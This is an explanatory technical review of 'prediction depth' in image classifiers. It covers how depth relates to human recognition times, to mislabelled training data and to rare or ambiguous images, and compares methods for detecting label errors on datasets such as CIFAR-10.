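Their other evidence is that average depth puts the four datasets in an intuitive order, from Fashion MNIST up to CIFAR-100. However, Baldock and colleagues did not ask people to rank the tasks, and a random ordering of the four datasets would match this order one time in 24.

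Ranking tasks by how early a network's predictions settle can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. ResNet18 is slightly more accurate on SVHN than on Fashion MNIST, yet its predictions settle earlier on Fashion MNIST. This supports treating depth as a separate measure, but it also shows that the "right" order is debatable, since ranking by number of mistakes would make SVHN the easier task.

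The datasets also differ in ways that affect nearest-neighbour votes regardless of how typical an image is. Fashion MNIST has greyscale items on plain backgrounds, so two shirts can match closely pixel by pixel. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 500 training images each, while CIFAR-10 has 10 classes with 5,000 each. An equally typical image therefore has fewer potential neighbours from its own class in CIFAR-100, and the vote can be split among more classes. Even a perfect ranking of datasets would not show that the images settled early within one dataset are the easy ones.

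### Comparison with how long people need to see an image

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, compared prediction depth with human performance on individual images. They took 2,500 photographs from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, a test set of household objects photographed at home from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Viewers saw each photograph, cropped around its object, for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A scrambled pattern followed to interrupt further processing, and viewers chose one of 50 object names with no time limit.

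Seven people saw each image at each duration, and after removing faulty images Mayo and colleagues had 200,382 answers for 4,771 images. They defined an image's minimum viewing time as the shortest duration at which most viewers named the object correctly. The shortest times are the least reliable because most participants used their own computers, and many screens probably showed a 17-millisecond image for about twice as long. In a laboratory check with 12 people and a fast screen, accuracy at 17 milliseconds was about half what it was online.

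Mayo and colleagues applied the 2021 study's rule to a ResNet-50, but used linear probes in place of nearest-neighbour votes. In both datasets, correctly classified images that people needed longer to recognise settled in later layers on average. For misclassified images, the layer had little relation to how long people needed.

This limit fits the definition. When a network misclassifies a hammer as a screw, the depth is the layer where "screw" settled, and there is no strong reason for that to depend on how quickly people recognise the hammer. The limit also considerably restricts the measure's use, because a version of the network fine-tuned on the 50 classes misclassified 1,475 of the 4,771 images, about three in ten, and people cannot predict which images will be misclassified unless they already have the labels.

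The way the probes were trained could affect the ImageNet half of the result. Mayo and colleagues say they trained them "using the ImageNet training and validation set", and all the ImageNet pictures in the experiment came from that validation set. If they fitted the probes to those pictures, the probes could have reproduced some labels early because they had already been trained on them. The ObjectNet pictures do not have this problem, so the agreement between the two halves is reassuring.

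Mayo and colleagues show the relationship in graphs and give no correlation coefficient for depth alone. They combined depth with two other measures: an estimate of the consistency score based on how early in training the network gets an image right, and the smallest change to an image's pixels that changes the network's answer. A statistical model using all three sorted images into short, medium and long viewing times with 47.7% accuracy. Guessing would give 33% if the three groups were equally large, but they probably are not, since most images in both datasets are easy for people. A model could therefore beat 33% just by favouring the largest group.

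The same research group had earlier made a stronger claim. In *Growing ObjectNet*, a workshop paper based on about 140,000 judgments, Mayo, Lu and colleagues (2022) wrote that these three measures predict minimum viewing time "with high accuracy". The later figures support a real but loose relationship.

According to Mayo and colleagues, images that people recognise quickly are more prototypical, while difficult ones are atypical in many different ways, often with poor lighting or something blocking the object. This agrees with the clocks and birds displayed in the 2021 study. But when Mayo and colleagues compared viewing times with existing human annotations of 16 properties, such as pose, background and partial view, they found no clear trend. "Typical" remains a judgment about how the images look as a whole, and nobody has reduced it to a list of features.

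Prediction depth is less reliable for ranking whole datasets by difficulty, although the order of the four datasets in the 2021 study happened to match intuition. People found ImageNet and ObjectNet about equally hard, with nearly the same mix of easy and difficult images. ResNet-50, however, classified 87% of the ImageNet pictures correctly and only 60% of the ObjectNet ones, and Mayo and colleagues note that ObjectNet scores as much harder on difficulty measures computed from models, including prediction depth. A dataset can therefore have a large average depth because it differs from the network's training data, without being any harder for a person.

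### Comparison with how long people take to answer

Several studies have compared network layers or processing steps with human reaction times, but none used prediction depth as Baldock and colleagues defined it.

The closest measure is the "solution layer" in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026). People saw three pictures, two of the same object from different viewpoints and one of another object, and picked the odd one out. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials. The network, a transformer called VGGT, was trained to predict depth and camera position from sets of photographs, not on this task. At each of its 24 layers, Bonnen and colleagues took the picture least similar to the other two as the layer's choice. The solution layer is the first layer where this choice is right and stays right in every later layer.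 Unlike prediction depth, it depends on the correct answer and needs no labelled neighbours.

When Bonnen and colleagues grouped trials by solution layer, the correlation between layer and average reaction time was 0.80, and reaction time rose by about 31 milliseconds per layer. The group averages ranged from 3.2 to 4.2 seconds. After they controlled for the network's confidence, the correlation was 0.16. The two correlations are not directly comparable, because the first comes from 19 group averages, in which most of the variation between single trials has cancelled out. The second must come from individual trials, since a correlation of 0.16 over 19 points would not be close to significant and theirs was highly significant. It means that solution layer accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in reaction time that confidence leaves unexplained. Bonnen and colleagues caution that the match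 between people and the network may reflect the shared difficulty of the task rather than a shared way of solving it. People also move their eyes between the pictures, while the network processes them in a single pass.

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, gave 18 language models the names of 19 animals. Thirteen were typical of their category, such as a salmon for fish, and six were atypical, such as a whale for mammals. The study has the advantage that researchers had decided which animals were typical before anyone looked at a network. Hu and colleagues measured "time to decision", the layer from which a model consistently ranks the correct category above one wrong alternative. They liken this to prediction depth, but they read each layer with the model's own output step, and they assign the highest possible value when a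 model never ranks the correct answer higher.

Decisions generally came later for the atypical animals, and for similar items in other tasks, such as naming a state capital that is not the state's largest city. But each atypical animal was paired with a plausible wrong answer (fish, for the whale) and the typical ones were not (mammal, for the salmon), so the delay could come from the wrong answer as much as from the animal being unusual. In a second experiment, which also included two vision transformers and distorted photographs, Hu and colleagues found that adding measures taken across the layers predicted human accuracy, response times and similar data better than the final layer alone.

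Butkus, Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, used CIFAR-10, one of the datasets in the 2021 study, but measured time steps instead of layers. Their network processes each image up to five times and combines the answers from all five steps. They penalised it during training for relying on later steps, so it learned to use them mainly where they improved the answer. It relied least on later steps for standard-looking images and most for ambiguous or atypical ones. Its time per image had a correlation of 0.30 with human reaction time, which fell only to 0.26 after they controlled for image difficulty. The correlation with how much people disagreed about the label was 0.16. Both the network and people were fastest on cars and slowest on deer, but the network was slow on horses, which people recognised quickly.

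These correlations make it plausible that images people find easy also need less processing in a network. However, an ordinary ResNet18 is not trained to finish early, unlike a network that is penalized for processing time.

Older experiments on speed and accuracy are less informative here because they varied how long people had to answer. *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time* (2020) compared people with a network that can stop at several exits, and found that human accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images tended to rise as the allowed time increased from 200 to 1,000 milliseconds. In *SATBench* (2022), people had to answer at a timed beep so that the difficulty of each image would not affect the response time. *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?* (2016) compared rapid human decisions with scores from different network layers and suggested that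 people may rely on features of intermediate complexity. It examined which layers best match human decisions overall, but not whether a network settles early on the images that people recognise easily.

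## Mislabelled training examples: why they are settled late

The mislabelled clock from CIFAR-100 is a single example of a prediction that settles at the output. To study wrong labels more generally, Baldock and colleagues randomised 40% of the labels in the CIFAR-10 training split, kept the new labels fixed, and trained VGG16 on this data with five seeds. Training took 15,000 steps, compared with 6,000 on the original labels.

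### From the true class to the given label

Suppose one of the altered images is a photograph of a ship relabelled "frog". Once the network has fitted its training data, it outputs "frog" for this picture. Baldock and colleagues placed k-NN probes along the network and plotted their accuracy at each layer as four curves.

| Curve | Images | Label that counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Training images with unchanged labels | Given label |
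| Mislabelled | Training images with randomised labels | Given label ("frog") |
| Restored | The same images as in the mislabelled curve | Original label ("ship") |
| Test | Images outside the training data | Original label |

In the early layers, the network represents mislabelled images much like other members of their original class, so the probes tend to classify a ship labelled "frog" as a ship. In later layers, the probes switch to "frog", so the restored curve (accuracy on the original labels) falls and the mislabelled curve (accuracy on the given labels) rises. The clean curve has no such reversal because its images' given and original labels are the same. The test curve shows the same probes' accuracy on images that were not used in training.

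Baldock and colleagues saw the same sequence during training. The network first predicts the original classes of the relabelled images, then accuracy peaks and it starts to learn the random labels. They compared the two sets of curves because predictions that settle in early layers also tend to be learned early in training. The results were similar across the five seeds.

These curves are accuracies over many images, and Baldock and colleagues did not report prediction depths for this experiment. But the restored curve gives a lower bound on the share of images whose predictions settle after a given layer. If the probe at some layer predicts "ship" and the network's final answer is "frog", that image's prediction must settle after that layer. So if the restored curve were at 70% at layer 8 (an invented figure), at least 70% of the images with fitted wrong labels would have a depth greater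 than 8.

### Counting the votes

Much of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose that each label has a probability $p$ of being redrawn uniformly over all $K$ classes, and that a share $q_c$ of a picture's 30 neighbours truly belongs to class $c$. If the layer has arranged the images without regard to the redrawn labels, the expected number of votes for class $c$ is

$$V_c = 30\left[(1-p)\,q_c + \frac{p}{K}\right].$$

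In a layer that groups the ten classes perfectly, all 30 neighbours of the ship are ships. With $p = 0.4$, "ship" gets about 19 votes and "frog" gets about one.

| Neighbours of the ship | How labels are redrawn | Votes for "ship" | Votes for "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ships | Over all ten classes | 19.2 | 1.2 |
| All ships | Over the nine wrong classes | 18.0 | 1.3 |
| Half ships, the rest spread evenly | Over all ten classes | 10.2 | 2.2 |

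The 2021 paper describes the labels only as "randomized (and fixed)" and does not state whether a redraw could return the true class. The argument holds either way, because the difference changes the vote by only about one. It matters more for the restored curve at the output. For a network that fits every given label, that curve must end at 10% if a redraw could return the true class and at zero otherwise.

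With a 19 to 1 lead for "ship", a standard probability bound puts the chance that "frog" ties or beats it below two in a million, if the neighbours' labels are independent draws. A fitted wrong label therefore almost certainly cannot settle in such a layer. The network first has to move the picture part of the way towards other images labelled "frog". If the neighbourhood is a mixture of ships and images labelled "frog", "frog" wins once those images make up more than three eighths of the neighbourhood, or 12 of the 30.

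The last row of the table shows that the argument still holds when the layer separates the classes much less cleanly. Uniform noise adds the same number of expected votes to every class, so it doesn't change their order. "Frog" can win only if more of the neighbours are real frogs than real ships, or if the layer has already responded to the given labels. The first case does happen. For example, if a cat that looks like a dog is randomly labelled "dog", the prediction can settle early even though the label is wrong.

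The definition of prediction depth thus guarantees only that if a layer groups images by true class, a fitted wrong label settles after that layer. It does not guarantee that a network that has fitted thousands of wrong labels still has such a layer, because training on those labels also changes the early weights. The first convolution of VGG16 already keeps enough detail for a linear probe to reproduce every training label, so a network could in principle regroup the images near the input. It took experiments to show that the early layers keep the true grouping.

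### Evidence from the shape of the classes

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found the same thing without using neighbours. Baldock and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that early layers generalise while later layers memorise. In their main experiment, Stephenson and colleagues used VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, with half the labels redrawn at random. They trained without weight decay or other regularisation for 1,000 passes through the data or until the network fitted more than 99% of its training labels, and repeated the analysis with ten seeds.

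They measured a quantity called manifold capacity. At a given layer, the embeddings of 50 images from one class form a cloud of points, and CIFAR-100 gives 100 such clouds. Now flip a coin for each cloud to send it to side A or side B, and try to separate the two sides with a flat boundary. The more numbers each embedding has, the easier this is. Let $N$ be the count of numbers at which about half of the coin-flip arrangements can be separated. The capacity for $P$ clouds is

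$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N}.$$

If the 100 clouds need 500 numbers, the capacity is 0.2. Smaller, tighter clouds might need only 250, which gives 0.4. If the points labelled as one class have nothing in common, the capacity falls to its minimum of $2/50 = 0.04$. Stephenson and colleagues computed the capacity from a theory that uses the size, dimension and relative positions of the clouds, and checked the theory against direct counts.

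For the images with redrawn labels, the researchers analysed the same embeddings twice, forming the clouds first by given label and then by original label. High capacity in the first analysis would mean that the layer groups the images by the labels it was trained on, and high capacity in the second that it still groups them by what they show.

When test accuracy peaked, the clouds formed by original label were as well separated as those of the test images, and their capacity rose through the layers. For the clouds formed by given label, capacity stayed near its minimum in every layer. After the network had fitted the random labels, the early layers looked almost the same as before. From the twelfth of the 13 convolutions onwards, the network now split up the groups that the early layers had formed, and capacity rose sharply for the given labels and dropped for the original ones.

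Stephenson and colleagues were surprised that capacity rose so abruptly, because earlier work had led them to expect a gradual change with depth. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the capacity of the given-label clouds stayed at its minimum until the last two layers they analysed. However, capacity describes whole clouds and would hardly change if a few images regrouped earlier than the rest, so an abrupt rise does not show that every mislabelled image switches at the same layer.

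The pattern also appeared in AlexNet, an older image classifier, though more weakly, and in a ResNet-18 that had fitted only part of Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It held for CIFAR-100 across a wide range of noise levels. But in a five-layer network trained on artificial data, the given-label clouds began to separate after the second layer. Where the regrouping starts depends on the network and the task, and "late" can mean the middle of a small network.

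These experiments allowed a redrawn label to match the true class so that it would contain no information about the picture. If every redrawn label had to be wrong, a picture labelled "frog" could not show a frog, and a network could use this to predict the new labels slightly better than chance. When the true class is included, a network can fit a redrawn label only by memorising it.

A common explanation for the difference between layers is that the training signal shrinks on its way back from the output, so that early layers hardly respond to wrong labels. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, still give this as the simplest account. But Stephenson and colleagues measured the gradients, the quantities that determine how much each weight changes, and found that they did not vanish in the early layers. Their own account is that images with random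 labels share few features with others of the same given label, so their pulls on the weights largely cancel early in training. (They also reset individual layers to earlier weights, which tests where the wrong labels are stored and not where the images regroup.)

In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained several networks with 20% to 100% of the labels redrawn, then used the embeddings and the corrupted labels to build a probe that classifies new images. For each class, the probe finds the subspace that captures 99% of the variation among that class's training embeddings. It assigns a new image to the class whose subspace lies at the smallest angle to the image's embedding.

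In all but one case, the probe at some layer classified test images much more accurately than the network did. Its accuracy was more than double the network's in the best case for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and nearly triple for a convolutional network on Fashion MNIST. A few other probes did comparably well. Alain and Bengio had avoided networks of this kind because they expected probe measurements on them to be meaningless.

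The comparison favours the probe somewhat because it sets the best of several layers against a single output. The useful layer was also not always an early one. Ketha and Ramaswamy also ran the reverse experiment, building probes from corrupted labels on networks trained only with correct ones. In some cases these probes recovered many of the corrupted labels. A label can therefore be readable at some layer even if the network was never trained on it.

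### The same image outside the training data

When the photograph of the ship is in the validation split, the network and its early probes will usually both predict "ship", so the prediction settles early. Baldock and colleagues describe mislabelled images as having a small depth when held out and a large one when trained on. For the held-out images, the votes for the class that most models predict grow steadily through the layers, as they do for easy images.

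How late an example settles therefore depends on both the image and the label it was trained on. The ship photograph is not difficult in itself, and with its correct label it would probably settle early in the training split as well.

A large training depth does not prove that a label is wrong, either. Baldock and colleagues found that a correctly labelled bird in flight against a blue background can look like an aeroplane to the network, which then processes the picture much as it would a mislabelled one. They warn that this similarity makes it hard to filter out wrong labels without also discarding unusual examples.

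### Finding label errors from hidden layers

If an early or middle layer still groups a mislabelled image with its true class, a researcher could look there for label errors. The output is a poor place to look after training, because a network that has fitted a wrong label predicts that label. A researcher could also follow the outputs during training. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that predictions stay uncertain for longer on mislabelled images than on correctly labelled ones. But uncertainty alone does not reliably separate mislabelled images from hard ones with correct labels, so the method also tracks how persistently the predictions disagree with the given label.

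Chaudhry and colleagues used the last hidden layer, just before the classifier. They compressed its embeddings, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each of two classes while limiting the influence of outliers, and flagged an image if its embedding fitted the other class's distribution more than twice as well as that of its given class. For their main tests, they mislabelled a random 5% of medical images. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, with a pretrained DenseNet121, the method found 84.7% of the errors, while confident learning, an established method based on the network's outputs, found 42.3%.

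That gap overstates the benefit of looking inside the network. Confident learning flagged images more conservatively, and 94% of those it flagged were real errors, compared with 84% for the new method. When Chaudhry and colleagues compared the methods across all possible thresholds, the two often performed similarly, so part of the gap comes from where each method sets its threshold. The new method's advantage was smaller for networks trained from scratch. On a breast ultrasound set with only 546 training images, every method did badly, and the new one found 7.4% of the errors with DenseNet121. Chaudhry and colleagues did not test other layers, but they suggest doing so next.

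The last hidden layer is also a risky choice, because the regrouping should be most complete there. In a preliminary paper, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) show how this layer changes as training continues. They fine-tuned two pretrained networks, a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, for 40 passes through the data, after which the networks had fitted 99 to 100% of the wrong labels. One dataset was the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, a set of CIFAR-10 images labelled by human annotators. In this version, 40.2% of the labels are wrong.

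Each method was scored by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Early in training, comparing final-layer embeddings with the class averages worked best. By the end of training, the AUC of this method had fallen to between 0.79 and 0.84. Only 7% of the mislabelled examples in the vision transformer, and almost none in the ConvNeXt, still had embeddings closer to another class than to the one they were labelled with.

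This probably explains why Chaudhry and colleagues had more success with the same layer. They trained for at most 16 passes through the training data when they started from pretrained networks, and kept the version that did best on a validation set, so their networks may not have fitted all the wrong labels.

Li and colleagues got a better result from gradients. For each image, they calculate how much the training error would change each weight in the last four blocks of the network, then rescale these values to keep only their pattern. The pattern depends on the embeddings entering each block and on the given label. An image of a ship labelled "frog" has the embeddings of a ship and the error signal of a frog, so its pattern matches neither class well until the label is changed to "ship". They try the most similar other class as the label and flag the image if the pattern then fits better.

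On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, this method gave an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96. In the vision transformer, it flagged 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of its flags were correct. When Li and colleagues used only the last block, they lost part of the signal, but adding the three blocks before it recovered that part. This agrees with the idea that fitting wrong labels changes the earlier layers less. The evidence is indirect, though, because gradients mix the embeddings with label information passed back from the output.

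### Random noise and human mistakes

The vote calculation depends on errors being spread evenly over the classes, but people's errors are not, as Northcutt and colleagues' example of the tiger and the cheetah illustrates. If annotators labelled 40% of cats as "dog" and made no other mistakes, the expected vote in a layer that groups cats perfectly would be 18 for "cat" to 12 for "dog", instead of 19 to 1, and "dog" would win by chance for about one cat in ten. If they labelled more than half of some recognisable kind of cat as "dog", "dog" would usually win wherever that kind formed its own group, and those wrong labels could settle early.

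*ChannelExplorer* (2025), which describes a tool for viewing a network's internal activity, includes a real example of such a group. Among 50 ImageNet images labelled "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat, some showed tigers, and these formed a separate cluster in the network's late layers. Neighbours within that cluster would all vote for the same wrong label. But the view included only images labelled "tiger cat", so it does not show whether correctly labelled tigers were close enough to outvote them.

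Human labelling mistakes and random ones seem to end up alike by the last layer. Li and colleagues tested both kinds in 19 combinations of dataset, noise and network for which they knew the true classes. After training, the class nearest to a mislabelled image in the final layer, apart from the one it was labelled as, was its true class in only 0 to 8% of cases. For CIFAR-10 this was always below the 11% expected from guessing, so the networks had moved these images away from their true classes, whether the mistakes were human or random.

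Human and random labelling errors should differ in the earlier layers. A cat labelled "dog" already has real dogs among its neighbours and doesn't have to move as far as a ship labelled "frog". Human errors should therefore settle somewhat earlier on average than random ones, but Li and colleagues did not measure the layer at which each image moved from its true class to its labelled class.

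## Ambiguous and rare examples

The prediction for a mislabelled image usually settles in a late layer when the network trains on that image and in an early layer when it doesn't. Other hard images have different combinations of these two depths, which Baldock and colleagues used to sort them into types.

### Four combinations of two depths

For each image, the researchers averaged the prediction depth over the runs that held the image out, and separately over the runs that trained on it. The held-out depth reflects how hard it is to classify the image when the network hasn't trained on it. The training depth reflects how hard it is to group the image with others that share its given label. The researchers plotted one depth against the other, and the corners of the plot correspond to four extreme types of image.

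| Type | Depth when held out | Depth when trained on | CIFAR-10 birds near this corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small | Small | Small garden birds |
| Looks like a different class | Small | Large | Birds flying against a blue background, taken for aeroplanes |
| Ambiguous unless the label is given | Large | Small | Ostriches |
| Ambiguous | Large | Large | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

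These are the ends of two continuous scales, and many images lie between them. The two depths are usually similar when the consensus class (the most common prediction among models that did not train on the image) matches the given label, but they can differ greatly when it doesn't, because training then has to change the network's answer.

The four types come entirely from the network's behaviour, so their names are interpretations. An image near the "ambiguous" corner could look clear to a person who knows the species. Baldock and colleagues contrast the types with an earlier scheme by Hooker and colleagues, who asked people to sort difficult images into categories such as "corrupted image" and "multiple-object image".

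### How the votes change through the layers

To see how ResNet18 processes each type of example, Baldock and colleagues took the 100 CIFAR-10 images closest to each corner. At every layer, they recorded the average share of k-NN votes for the given label and for the consensus class when these images were held out.

For easy images, the labelled class's share of the vote grows steadily from layer to layer. When an image looks like a different class, such as a bird mistaken for an aeroplane, the vote shifts in almost the same way, but towards a class other than the given label.

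Images that are ambiguous unless the label is given start with a moderate share of votes for their given label, but in the later layers those votes shift to another class. Baldock and colleagues suggest that such an image may resemble both its own class and another one. Images classed simply as ambiguous start with few votes for either the given label or the consensus class. The consensus class reaches a moderate share in the later layers, and for a sizeable fraction of these images it is the same as the given label.

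A large held-out depth can mean that the network reached a correct answer and then changed it, or that it had no clear answer until the late layers. In both cases the models agreed with each other much less than on the other two types of example.

### Hard images that settle early

The networks' predictions for held-out images that look like a different class settle about as early as those for easy images, even though they are nearly always wrong. These images are an exception to the rule that hard examples settle late.

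The rule also has an exception in the training split. A network is likely to misclassify a picture of an ostrich that it did not train on, but once it has trained on that picture, its prediction of "bird" settles in an early layer. Only the ambiguous images have predictions that settle in late layers in both splits.

*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* also found hard images that settle early. It used CIFAR-10H, which adds 51 human annotations to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and compared three measures of difficulty for each image: its prediction depth in a VGG16 with 89.93% accuracy, the share of its neighbours in raw pixel space that have a different label, and how much annotators disagreed with the given label.

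Most images that were easy by all three measures were aeroplanes or ships, but VGG16 misclassified some of them. One was a truck photographed without its cabin, which the network classified as a ship in a very early layer. VGG16 settled late on some images that people found easy. In some photographs of aeroplanes, the nearest neighbours suggested that the network had treated the vapour trail as a bird's neck or leg, or as a branch. For other images that people found hard, the network settled early on the right answer because the training data contained a very similar picture.

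The researchers found these cases by browsing with an interactive tool and gave no counts, so it is unclear how common each kind is. Under the human measure, an image would count as extremely hard for people if all 51 annotators called it "cat" but its given label was "dog", even though none of them had trouble with it.

### From 25% to 98% on 100 selected images

If a network's early layers classify an ostrich correctly but its later layers don't, taking the prediction from an earlier layer should help. Baldock and colleagues tested this on the 100 CIFAR-10 images closest to the "ambiguous unless the label is given" corner. The full ResNet18 classified 25% of them correctly when they were held out of training, while a k-NN vote at layer 4, after the third of the network's eight blocks, classified 98% correctly.

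This is a striking difference, but the way they selected the images accounts for most of it. Here are invented votes for one ostrich.

| Probe | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on | deer | deer | bird | bird | bird | bird | bird | bird | bird | bird | bird |
| Held out | deer | deer | bird | bird | bird | bird | bird | bird | deer | deer | deer |

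This picture belongs near the corner because its training depth is 2 and its held-out depth is 8. A training depth of 2 also means that the vote at layer 4 must be "bird" when the network has trained on the picture. The question is how much that vote changes when the picture is held out.

The vote hardly changes at layer 0, because the probe compares raw pixels, which training does not affect. The neighbours are the same except for the random tenth of images left out of each run and the picture itself, if it was counted as its own neighbour. The embeddings at layer 4 depend on training, but leaving one picture out of 45,000 should change the early weights very little, so the vote will usually still be "bird". We would therefore expect roughly 100% accuracy at layer 4 from the selection alone, provided that most of the 100 images had training depths of 4 or less.

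The low accuracy at the output has a similar explanation. A held-out depth of 8 means that the vote at layer 7 differs from the final answer. If the vote is "bird" at layer 4, the final answer can be "bird" only if the vote switches to another class and back. If the vote changes only once after layer 4, the final answer is wrong.

Baldock and colleagues also chose a middle layer after plotting the votes for these same 100 images. Choosing the layer using some images and measuring accuracy on others would have been a cleaner test.

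If later layers almost never overturned a correct early vote, even the 100 images closest to this corner would have been far from it, so the result is good evidence that ResNet18 sometimes moves an image away from its correct class. It offers little guidance on making a classifier more accurate, because nobody can compute a new photograph's training depth without knowing its label and training on it.

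The possible gain from these images is also small. They are 100 out of 50,000, so correcting 73 would raise overall accuracy by about 0.15 percentage points. Using layer 4 for every image would also change predictions for the others, including the ambiguous ones, whose early votes are often wrong. Baldock and colleagues did not explore practical uses beyond this demonstration, and they state that they do not claim a smaller prediction depth is enough for good accuracy.

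### Right at an early layer and wrong at the output

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, had already found many such cases without selecting images by depth. They attached six small classifiers to each of four kinds of convolutional network, at points between about 15% and 90% of the total computation. Each classifier shrinks the embedding and then applies a single dense layer. In their main case study, a VGG-16 trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, they froze the original weights and trained only the added classifiers, so the network's own predictions stayed the same.

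This VGG-16 was right on 59% of the test images. On another 16%, the final answer was wrong but at least one internal classifier was right, so a perfect rule for choosing among the seven answers would have reached 75% accuracy. The corresponding gaps were 4 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on CIFAR-100 and 14 on Tiny ImageNet. Kaya and colleagues report that at least one internal classifier was right on up to about half of a network's errors.

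That last figure needs a baseline, because six extra answers give six extra chances to be right. On CIFAR-10, six independent random guesses would include the correct class with probability

$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47.$$

Four points is also roughly half of the errors on CIFAR-10, where the networks misclassified 6 to 9% of the images. The CIFAR-10 result alone is therefore weak evidence that the later layers turn correct answers into wrong ones. Tiny ImageNet provides stronger evidence, because random guessing would include the right class only 3% of the time, while VGG-16's internal classifiers included it for 39% of the errors (16 of 41 points). Internal classifiers guess better than chance, so a fair baseline is above 3%. A better baseline would be how often the guesses of six retrained copies of the full network include the right class.

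Without the label, it is hard to tell which of a network's answers is right. When an internal classifier was right and the output wrong, the classifier's average confidence was about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct internal predictions. Kaya and colleagues tried an early-exit rule that accepts the first sufficiently confident answer. With the original weights frozen, this raised VGG-16's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 58.6% to at most 60.4%. Always picking a correct answer when there was one would have given 75%.

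For 46 test images, only the first internal classifier was right. Kaya and colleagues think that the first classifier responds to the most prominent object in such images, while later layers pick up confusing details. In one picture of a banana, a map of the influential pixels highlighted the fruit's overall shape for the first classifier and its exposed top for the final one, which misclassified the picture as "ice cream". This explanation is plausible for the pictures they show, but they did not test it by removing the details.

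They also studied a network with a known source of error. An attacker had trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 to classify any picture with a small white square in the corner as "dog". On pictures with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the output 12%. The correct class was readable through most of the layers, and the planted error replaced it near the end.

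*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* describes a group of test images, many of them cats, for which the k-NN votes in VGG16's inner layers gave the correct class but the output did not. It attributes this to the images lying near the network's decision boundary, or to the network not having fitted this kind of image well enough. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) found the same tendency in average accuracy. It divided a VGG-19 and a vision transformer into five stages each and trained new classifiers on the intermediate outputs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was usually highest with the last one or two stages removed. The gain varied with the network and the classifier, and the averages do not show which images benefited.

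### Why rare examples look like noise

A photograph of an unusual bird and a photograph of a ship mislabelled "frog" both have few neighbours in the early layers that share their given label. When the network trains on these photographs, its predictions for them therefore settle in late layers.

The held-out depth helps to tell the rare bird from the ship, because the bird has no obvious class and usually settles late when held out too. But this does not separate every valid image from the errors. The bird against a blue sky has the same two depths as a mislabelled image, and rare kinds of bird have similar depths to blurred or corrupted photographs. Baldock and colleagues describe this as a fairness problem, because filtering out noisy labels could also remove valid images of rare groups.

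Feldman and Zhang measured how much accuracy can depend on such images. On CIFAR-100, they searched for training images that a network had to memorise and that also made it noticeably more accurate on some test image of the same class. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, of which 774 depended on a single training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training data, ResNet50's accuracy over 100 runs fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss:

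$$0.0888 \times (72.14 - 45.38) \approx 2.38 \text{ points, out of } 2.54.$$

Some of this loss comes from near-duplicates and photographs from the same session, not from rare types. These made up most of the pairs with the strongest influence and are especially common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same set of photographs. Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their usefulness, so a filter based on prediction depth would remove a different set and might cause a smaller loss.

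Their ImageNet experiment is closer to what a crude filter would do. When they removed every image with a memorisation score of at least 0.3, nearly a third of the training set, accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number of images at random. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones, even though some were mislabelled.

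### Separating rare examples from wrong labels

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) argue that measures taken during ordinary training do not distinguish between several kinds of hard example. They instead train a network on one half of the data until it fits every label, continue training on the other half alone, and record when it forgets each example from the first half. The second half contains many correctly labelled ships, so the network quickly goes back to predicting "ship" for the mislabelled ship. The second half contains little that contradicts the label of a rare bird, so the network forgets the bird more slowly.

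To test how rarity affects the measures, Maini and colleagues merged the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 larger ones, each made of five subgroups of 32 to 500 images. Networks learned images from small subgroups later, but when they forgot an image depended little on the size of its subgroup. The test did not include prediction depth. Since depth correlates with how late a network learns an image, it probably shares the weakness of depending on rarity.

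On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels changed at random, forgetting time found the wrong labels with an AUC of 0.938, compared with 0.740 for learning time. Combining the two gave an AUC of 0.958. Some measures from ordinary training did better than forgetting time in Maini and colleagues' own results, although they claim that forgetting time beat the alternatives on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, the network's confidence in the given label, averaged over training, had an AUC of 0.947, and another measure did better than forgetting time on CIFAR-100.

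The difference was clearer after removing the flagged examples and retraining. On CIFAR-10 without added noise, removing the images that the network learned last reduced accuracy more than removing images at random. Removing the images that it forgot first did less harm than random removal, and improved accuracy when the labels were noisy. The method needs a suitable learning rate in the second stage, because the network forgets almost nothing if the rate is very small and may forget everything if it is very large.

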